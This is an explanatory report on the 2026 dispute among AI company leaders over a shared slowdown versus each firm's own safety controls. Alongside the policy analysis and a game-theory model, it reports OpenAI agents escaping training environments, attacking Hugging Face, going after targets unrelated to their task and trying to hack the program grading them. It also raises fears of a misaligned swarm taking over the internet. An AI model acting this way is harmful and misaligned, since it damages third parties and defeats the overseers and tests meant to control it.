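# A shared AI slowdown or each company's own controls: the debate over how to make releases safer

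## The two routes, and the stages of a model's life at which they act

In September 2026 the heads of the largest artificial intelligence companies disagreed in public about how to make new AI systems safe. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asking AI companies to slow down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI by half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the same evening. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that each company can make its own models safe without waiting for the others. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, made a similar argument at a conference that day. He said that companies should pause products they find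 unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

On the collective route, several competitors accept the same limit, by agreement or by law. On the unilateral route, each company decides for itself when to hold back a model, and no rival has to follow. Nobody in the exchange defended releasing an unsafe model. The participants disagreed about whether a company deciding alone will hold back often enough and early enough. How early is early enough depends on how a company builds a model.

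### From pre-training to general release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds it takes it through roughly six stages, which overlap a good deal.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The company runs huge quantities of text, code and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the data well. In later training, engineers make the model usable by rewarding it for following instructions, solving problems and refusing dangerous requests. They also try to align it, or make it act as people intend. In testing, staff and outside assessors measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and they look for ways around its safeguards. Internal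 deployment often begins before testing ends, with employees using the model in their work, including building the next model. A limited release gives access to selected customers or testers, and a general release lets anyone use the model. If the company also publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model later.

Zuckerberg's example of restraint, a delayed release, comes at the end of this sequence. Meta held back Muse, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), for several months to work on safety and security. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes his remark that Meta had not asked anyone else to hold back first. By the time a company delays a release, the model exists, thieves can try to steal its weights, and employees may already be using it. A decision about release could not have prevented the incidents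 Quiroz-Gutierrez reported from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped their training environments and hacked outside targets.

Late controls still have defenders. An opinion article in the Observer favours slowing the deployment of AI rather than its development. It uses the example of the pharmaceutical industry, where laboratories routinely handle dangerous compounds but drugs must pass safety testing before they reach pharmacies. The comparison holds for harms that customers might do with a model, but it is weaker for a system that can act over a computer network while still in the laboratory.

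A pause on training acts at the start of a model's life. If a company never starts the pre-training run, there is no model to steal, misuse or lose control of. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so whoever orders the pause must act on a forecast, whereas a company deciding on a release has measurements of the actual model. Computing power is the usual substitute for test results. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold of computation, because most researchers treat computation as a good proxy for how powerful a model will be.

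Some controls fall between the two ends. Amodei proposed one in a second essay, published on 30 November. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait applies at internal deployment, and Amodei intends it to slightly slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*.

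The choice between the collective and unilateral routes does not determine how early in a model's life controls apply. Anthropic, acting alone, delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its weights and improve the quality of its alignment work. Zuckerberg's position also leaves room for early action, since he said firms could themselves pause development over safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). A collective control can also come as late as the release. Musk has proposed giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, an idea Huamani (2026) presents alongside the other executives' plans in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

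| Stage | One company alone | Several companies together |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks (2026) | A six-month halt to training above the level of GPT-4 (requested in 2023, never carried out) |
| Internal deployment | Anthropic's 14-day wait before research use (2026) | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days (proposed in 2026) |
| Release | Meta's delay of Muse by several months (2026) | Review of each new model by competitors (proposed in 2026) |

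The middle column lists only things that companies did or said they would do, while every entry in the right column is still a proposal. This favors the unilateral route, although in each case the company itself decided when to act and for how long.

### Pause, pacing and conditional stop

The debate involves three different proposals, and several executives support one while rejecting another. Press reports often obscure these differences by using "pause", "slowdown" and "halt" interchangeably.

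A pause stops all training or release of models above some level. It may last for a set time or until some condition holds, but it begins at once, whatever the tests of any particular model show. The Decoder reported that after 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted an open-ended pause, with no models more powerful than the existing ones until such models can meet agreed safety standards.

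Pacing, which Amodei calls for, means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In the September essay, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman made the same distinction. Huamani quotes him as expecting progress to remain rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be".

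Pacing is the hardest of the three to define. A pause has a start date and a conditional stop has a trigger, but neither Amodei nor Altman has named a rate of progress that would count as paced. Berkowitz remarked at the time that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what "slow" means. The waiting periods in the November essay are the closest thing to a number so far, but they limit one use of a finished model and don't limit how much more capable the next model may be.

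A conditional stop applies only when a model crosses a threshold, for instance when tests show a dangerous ability for which the company has no adequate safeguard. Until then, work continues at full speed. Amodei's plan for legislation contains such a stop. According to Gupta's summary, companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards. Amodei can support this and still reject a pause, because a developer that meets the standards never has to stop. In a post quoted by Huamani, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wrote of working out internationally when development should "slow or stop".

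Huang's advice to pause an unsafe product and Zuckerberg's account of Muse also describe conditional stops, so both camps accept some form of conditional stop. They disagree about who sets the threshold, who measures the model against it, and what happens to a company that carries on regardless. They partly agree on measurement. Zuckerberg called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice", according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Amodei goes further and asks for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company who would examine the training process as well as the finished model.

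Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than any of this, with a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. Casar argues that slowing development is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The 2023 letter and the promises that followed

The idea of a collective stop reached a wide public in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols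 for outside experts to audit. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

The request was narrower than people commonly think. The Future of Life Institute said it concerned a very small pool of developers and did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The institute also conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months.

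The signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the draft. Pranksters added some false names in the first days. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

No company paused. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Six months later, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) reported that OpenAI was pressing ahead with newer models while Meta and Amazon invested heavily in catching up. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) also concluded that the pause hadn't happened, but credited the campaign with making fear of AI respectable and helping to push governments into action. Amodei has since said that slowing down made little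 sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

Governments instead obtained voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires companies to make. In July 2023 seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made such commitments to the White House. They promised to test models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased weights from theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, and research social risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. The companies did not promise to withhold a model if its tests went badly. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the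 pause letter, told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments filled that gap on paper. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, accepted them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This is a conditional stop that applies from development onward. The companies agreed to it jointly, but each writes its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so in practice it belongs largely to the unilateral route.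 Auditors have since scored companies on both sets of promises.

By July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers had signed a statement that industry and government "may need the option to buy time", as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026).

### What would count as evidence that a route works

Promises and policies are easy to count, but they show only what a company intends. A route has worked only if it made a company delay or cancel a release or training run, offer a model to fewer people, or add safeguards, and if that change reduced risk.

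The first condition is stricter than it looks. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If OpenAI had joined the six-month pause that month, it would have earned credit for stopping a training run it had no plan to start. The same doubt applies to any delay that a company reports about itself. Products slip for ordinary commercial and engineering reasons, so to attribute the Muse delay to safety, an outsider would need to know the original launch date and what Meta found in the meantime. So far the public evidence for the motive is Zuckerberg's own account.

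Anthropic's delay of pre-training does better here, because the company announced a minimum length and a purpose. It isn't yet clear whether the delay meets the second condition. Six weeks of delay will reduce risk if Anthropic ends up with weights that are harder to steal or a model that is measurably better aligned, but will achieve much less if the same run simply starts later. A delay can also shift risk without reducing it. A rival may release a comparable model in the meantime, or the company may use its unreleased model for research, which would protect the public from misuse but not from a system that escapes control inside the company. The most convincing record would be a dated plan to go ahead, a test result that came before the decision to change that plan, and a later test by someone outside the company showing that the problem was gone.

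## What industry leaders argue for and against slowing down together

The executives made their arguments in a handful of essays and posts between September and November 2026, and on stage at Dreamforce, a conference that the software company Salesforce held in mid-September. Each of them runs a company that would gain or lose from a slowdown, so their arguments may reflect their companies' interests. They seldom answered one another point by point, but several of their premises conflict. On some of these, they disagree less than the headlines suggest.

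### Whether the market already rewards caution

Zuckerberg (2026) argued in a post of 15 September that every laboratory already has both the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace. He wrote that laboratories have this incentive because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" and because laboratories "face significant liability if their models cause harm". He also responded to the idea behind Amodei's proposal, that progress in capabilities should slow until alignment catches up. In his view, alignment is itself becoming one of the main capabilities on which companies compete, and "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". If he is right, competition speeds up safety work as well as other AI development, and slowing down would delay both.

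Huang reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He told the Dreamforce audience that safety is an engineering problem rather than a legal one, and that people can control AI systems because people build them, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He added that companies should not release products they have doubts about, and that the market will hold them to account. *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as calling the choice between speed and safety a false one: "You could definitely have both at the same time."

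Amodei accepts some of this, since Anthropic's founding strategy, which he calls the "race to the top", also relies on competition. He writes in the November essay that when a company shows that some responsible practice is possible, market-like forces push its rivals to copy it. His main example is hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can adopt any safety technique that Anthropic publishes.

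Amodei disagrees with Zuckerberg about how strongly competition also works against safety. In September Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and in November he called it "very real". Neither offers a measurement of which effect is stronger. Zuckerberg cites one delayed product, and Amodei cites the results of some conversations with recruits.

The newsletter writer thezvi questions the hiring evidence. He points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name a safety practice as their motive, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger objection starts from Amodei's concession that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If practices at the top are still inadequate, as thezvi believes, the field speeds up but remains unsafe.

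The incentive Zuckerberg describes, to keep customers, works well for faults that customers can see. They will abandon an agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files. But they have no such reason to abandon one that follows instructions too readily, and a person planning a cyberattack would prefer it. Customers also can't see a model that is still in development. Amodei's chief example is the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He notes that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The model was unreleased, so customers could not have punished OpenAI by abandoning the model.

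Liability covers some of this gap, since people who never used a product can still sue over the harm it does. Amodei wants to preserve it. In a passage of the November essay that thezvi quotes, he says AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. But he denies that liability is "enough alone to ensure safety", and thezvi agrees. One likely reason is that a lawsuit comes after the harm and can't recover more than the company owns. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned AI swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which may be more than the company responsible could pay.

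Huang's rule also depends on a company noticing that a product is unsafe before it can pause it. At the same conference, Amodei urged companies to respond to a competitor's accident by checking themselves for similar faults. "I'm sure we're not perfect", he said of his own firm. He and Zuckerberg both want outsiders to do some of the checking, but they disagree on whether that is enough. Amodei argued in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

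### What a company loses by stopping alone

Zuckerberg's best reply to the call for joint action is that Meta delayed Muse without it. He wrote that Meta did this as part of its ordinary work because it was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". But when a delay serves both the public and the company, the company has every reason to choose it without an agreement. Advocates of joint action are worried about delays that would help the public but hurt the company.

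In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost". They added that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company might be willing to accept a competitive disadvantage and still wonder what its caution achieves if a rival is about to build the same thing with fewer precautions.

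They conclude from this that the industry needs shared standards, so that "those who exercise greater caution" don't fall behind. As a first step, OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and the company calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Publishing the figures is a small sacrifice for OpenAI, which had regarded them as commercially sensitive.

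In mid-September, Altman had sounded more confident about companies acting alone. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that companies should not wait for legislation before giving the public grounds for confidence, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both statements fit Zuckerberg's position. OpenAI paused later that month, and by November Altman was writing about the pause's drawbacks. He may have changed his mind or only his emphasis. He never withdrew the September statement, and it is consistent with what he wrote in November if he believes that a company must hold back even when its rivals don't, but should not be put in that position.

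Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which implies that a company slowing down alone does sacrifice something. In November he wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. His argument is therefore that a company acting alone will stop less often, or for less time, than the risk warrants, not that it is unable to stop.

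None of these executives has estimated the loss from a delay, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much revenue or how many customers it lost by holding a release. Business Standard notes that both companies acknowledged the tension in their November statements. The size of the loss matters to the dispute because any willing company can take Zuckerberg's approach if a few months of delay do little harm, but very few will if they would lose their place at the frontier.

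Supporters of the collective route also disagree about who should bind the companies. Altman and Brockman's plan depends on agreement among the laboratories and gives governments no particular role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, whereas Amodei's depends on law. He prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as he wrote in the September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Because laws take time to pass, he also wants companies to set voluntary standards together in the meantime, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

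Competition law complicates that interim step because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), Amodei has said that companies cannot coordinate on pace without an exemption from the US government. Infobae also cites a Wired report that OpenAI had recently asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break the law. Altman has said publicly that the companies could begin without an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

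### What the time would be for

A slowdown is worthwhile only if the time is used well, and Amodei says this was his difficulty with the 2023 proposals. "What would you do with the extra time?" he asks in the September essay. He argues that models at the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like investigating human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He says current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

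Amodei's argument could also be used to justify waiting. If researchers can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023, they should learn even more from next year's, and the best time to slow down would always be a little later. His reply rests on the two developments that changed his mind. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because it helps to build its own successors. The Hugging Face incident also persuaded him that the same degree of misalignment in a more capable swarm could be catastrophic. On his account, the models have recently become informative and will soon become dangerous, so slowing down is useful only for a limited period.

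Developers currently check on models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work through a problem. Brockman expects this to become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He was making a different point, but his prediction is another reason to act early. If he is right, later models may be harder to learn from than current ones, and a year of study now would be worth more than a year later. OpenAI's essay accordingly proposes that the first agreed threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

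Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The Indian Express lists what he would do with it:

- improve "operational excellence", meaning the care with which laboratories run training and security day to day;
- align models better with human values;
- advance interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- test and evaluate models for longer.

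He adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how society should use the technology.

Critics who want more restraint doubt that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. He also doubts the companies' plans to speed up alignment research with AI, calling them nebulous.

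thezvi's complaint concerns what is missing from the argument. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks "very small" and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But thezvi finds no explanation of why he believes this, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. It is a fair complaint about a promise to stop, since an outsider would need to know which finding would trigger it.

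Amodei himself acknowledges that delaying AI would also harm people. He opens the September essay by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, which is why he feels the benefits of AI are urgent. His answer at Dreamforce was that companies are "making use of maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value that existing technology could provide, even if all development froze. He gave no source for the estimate, and existing technology would do little for patients whose cures depend on more capable models. But the estimate does suggest that most businesses could still get much more out of AI during a slowdown.

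Zuckerberg and Huang argue that no company needs a shared slowdown to make time for safety work, because a company that is building well already does that work as it goes. They don't argue that the extra time would be wasted.

### Slowing research or withholding products

Musk, one of the best-known supporters of pacing, quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, which asks companies to improve their models more slowly. But he said that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Huang's advice not to release doubtful products similarly focuses on releases, as does the Observer's proposal to slow deployment and leave laboratories alone.

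Altman thinks release is the wrong place to act. In his September post he said the policies OpenAI and Anthropic wrote years earlier were good for their time but mainly covered the release of finished models, whereas danger now also arises during development. He said OpenAI therefore writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model substantially more capable. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some results and penalising others.) Infobae connects the change to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during development, when a rule about releases would not have applied.

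Zuckerberg's post makes one promise about development. Meta has committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", and he invites other laboratories to do the same. This would limit the activity that most alarms Amodei without requiring other companies to agree. However, a majority share is a loose limit, because if Meta doubles its computing power, the amount left for research doubles too. Zuckerberg also gave no exact percentage and no way for outsiders to check it.

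People in both camps also worry that withholding products could concentrate power. A company that keeps improving its models without sharing the results will gradually gain abilities that nobody else has. In August, a month before the dispute, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*. He objected to the argument that AI is so dangerous that the only safe choice is to put it in very few hands, and said that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has historically gone badly. Altman listed the concentration of power as one of two ways AI could go very wrong, alongside the loss of human control, and gave a single laboratory with too much power as an example. A delay of several months, like Meta's, does little to concentrate power, but an open-ended hold on new capabilities could concentrate it a great deal unless research also slowed down.

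Zuckerberg distrusts collective plans partly because he fears concentrated control. He thinks safety comes from many companies and individuals having capable AI, and an agreement among a few leading laboratories would let them set everyone's pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft takes this objection seriously but still welcomed "deliberate pacing", as quoted by The Free Press Journal, on condition that a handful of entities does not control the mechanism. Infobae reports that he wants broad representation of countries, academic researchers and different fields. No existing body fits that description, so nobody has yet designed the kind of slowdown Microsoft supports.

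### Rivals abroad

Every American proposal to slow down has to deal with the possibility that China will not. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his plan, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. He says democratic countries may slow down so long as "authoritarian states" do not build powerful AI first, and he gives this as one reason for rejecting a full pause.

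He wants the United States to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, guarding models against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. thezvi reports that the November essay backs three bills in Congress along these lines. Anthropic makes the underlying case in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, which says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power because of innovation by American and allied companies and the export controls already in place.

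Both governments reacted coolly. President Trump said on 14 September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, and that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". In an editorial, the newspaper accused him of using safety as a pretext to restrain China and shut it out of global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

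The editorial points to a real strain in Amodei's plan, which asks China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to deny it chips. The two aims are compatible in principle, since rivals have often negotiated limits on weapons while competing in everything else. But the Global Times reacted to the chip controls and treated the safety proposal as a pretext. There has been some progress since then. In the November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

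How much time the condition allows depends on how far ahead the United States is, and opinions differ widely:

- Lifland puts the lead at far less than the many years of slowdown that he thinks safety requires. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing.
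- thezvi believes the lead is longer than Amodei allows, especially if the fear is that China would push the frontier forward a long way by itself.
- AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, holds that a slowdown is feasible provided that the United States gets serious about securing restraint from China in return.
- Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump.

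Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds his warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it must be, how long it must last, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If a modest Chinese lead would be tolerable, American companies have much more room to slow down than Amodei thinks.

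Technology companies have also long used the race with China to argue for looser regulation, military contracts and export controls, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The argument may still be true, but because it has been used to support several opposed policies, its popularity among executives is weak evidence for it.

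### Who stands to gain

The most common criticism of Amodei is that his plan would benefit his company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that competition is driving companies towards the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. When Amodei published the first essay, the company was preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is sincere, but doesn't think the industry should police itself or that Amodei should have so much power over the outcome.

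Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading after Amodei's second essay appeared. Investors evidently did not expect the proposals to hurt the company. But a single morning's trading can't show why the price moved, let alone why Amodei wrote the essay.

The American Conservative makes the charge more strongly, calling the plan a cartel. It argues that large companies can afford heavy regulation and small ones can't, so rules on pacing would protect Anthropic from newcomers and perhaps from open-source competitors. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine reports that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky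 now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. These reported ties are a good reason to let somebody other than the companies choose the evaluators, though they don't show that METR has been lenient with any company.

Amodei acknowledges the suspicion, writing that Anthropic has argued for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Infobae reports that he also told CBS he had always found it strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments. An executive who wanted only to entrench his firm would have little reason to volunteer that, though the offer requires nothing of him until a government takes it up.

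Opponents of a slowdown have interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train and run models, so it would profit if they followed Huang's advice to run as fast as possible. *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026), a Newsmax opinion article attacking Amodei, argues that limits on foreign sales could leave more and cheaper chips for a few large American AI companies, while chipmakers depend on selling in high volume around the world. The article concludes that Anthropic is seeking private advantage, but by the same reasoning Nvidia has just as much to gain from the opposite policy. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Huang and Amodei have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

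Meta's interest is less obvious. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judges that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will find it hard to catch up. A limit on the rate of progress could keep Meta behind. It could do the same to Musk's company, yet he supports pacing. Support that goes against a person's own interest deserves extra weight, but Musk's deserves less because he predicted that research will hardly slow, and on that view he was giving up very little.

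Google's public position is the least detailed. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, supported Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared. Two days later, Infobae counted only Anthropic as having committed in writing to admit outside evaluators, with OpenAI promising to follow. Google itself had made no promise by then. After the second essay, Common Dreams wrote that Amodei's plan had more detail and more explicit limits than anything from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI.

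Some critics don't want to leave either a shared slowdown or company controls to the industry. Karpf wants public regulation to change what the market rewards. Casar and Sanders, whose bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, think both camps are arguing over how to build something nobody should build. Casar's response to the November essay began, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Congress has been slow to take up either regulation or a ban, and Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

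Every position in the dispute at least partly suits the company that holds it, so knowing who would profit does not settle who is right. The statements are more useful as a public record of what each executive has accepted, which others can now hold them to. Zuckerberg has said that companies can and should delay unsafe products at their own expense, Huang that they should stop when a product is unsafe, and Amodei that Anthropic would stop altogether if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely. One early sign of whether the companies will act accordingly is mixed. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in since September but have given them less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

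## What models of competition predict about holding back a release

Zuckerberg thinks the market already gives a company enough reason to hold back an unsafe model, while Amodei thinks competition pushes the company to release it. Who is right depends on how much of the harm the company would pay for and how much business it would lose by waiting. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

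### Two companies, one decision each

Suppose two equal companies have each finished a model and must choose between releasing it now and holding it for more testing. The numbers here are invented and in millions of dollars. For each model, the extra testing would remove an expected harm of 1,000 (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). A company that skips the testing would bear 30 percent of that harm, or 300, through lawsuits, repairs and damage to its reputation. Other people would bear the rest.

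Holding back a release also costs money. A company that holds while its rival releases loses customers worth 500. If both hold, each loses only 100, because customers have no better product to switch to. A company that releases while its rival holds gains customers worth 400, for a net gain of 100 after subtracting its share of the harm.

| One company's result | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
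| It holds | −100 | −500 |
| It releases | +100 | −300 |

Releasing leaves the company 200 better off whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and each loses 300, although each would have lost only 100 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People outside the two companies do even worse, because they bear 1,400 of the 2,000 in expected harm.

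Whether a company holds back a release depends on its share of the harm. Leaving harm aside, a company ends up 500 worse off by holding than by releasing, whether its rival holds (−100 against +400) or releases (−500 against 0). It therefore holds if it would bear more than 500 of the 1,000 in harm, a share above 50 percent. Zuckerberg is right when the share is that high, because each company then holds for its own sake without any agreement. At lower shares, a company that considers only its own accounts will release, so Amodei is right.

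There is another boundary at 10 percent. A company that bears less than 100 of the harm would rather both companies release than both hold. Two such companies would have no reason to sign an agreement, and only a law or a sense of duty would make them wait. Voluntary agreements can help only when the share is between 10 and 50 percent.

The same company may be above 50 percent for faults that drive away its customers and below 10 percent for misuse that hurts only people who aren't its customers.

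Within the middle range, an agreement needs a penalty because each company still gains 200 by breaking it. The chance of detection multiplied by the fine must exceed 200. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine must be above 400. If they catch one in ten, it must be above 2,000, which is twice the harm the testing would have prevented. Greater liability would reduce the fine needed. If the law raised each company's share of the harm from 30 to 40 percent, the gain from a breach would fall to 100 and the required fine would halve.

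### Why companies pay for only part of the harm

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, explain why the share may be low for AI. Companies ordinarily have reason to make their products safe because customers pay less for products they know to be dangerous, courts make manufacturers compensate people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards. The three researchers think all of these pressures are weaker in AI than in most industries.

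Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Economists call this a negative externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it because the harm doesn't appear in their accounts. For example, biases in the software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend hurt the accused, not the buyer. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that no court could easily assign them to one company.

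A lawsuit cannot recover more than a company owns, so a company worth $100 billion that risks a $1 trillion disaster can bear at most a tenth of the loss. In the example, companies that bear less than a tenth would not even want an agreement.

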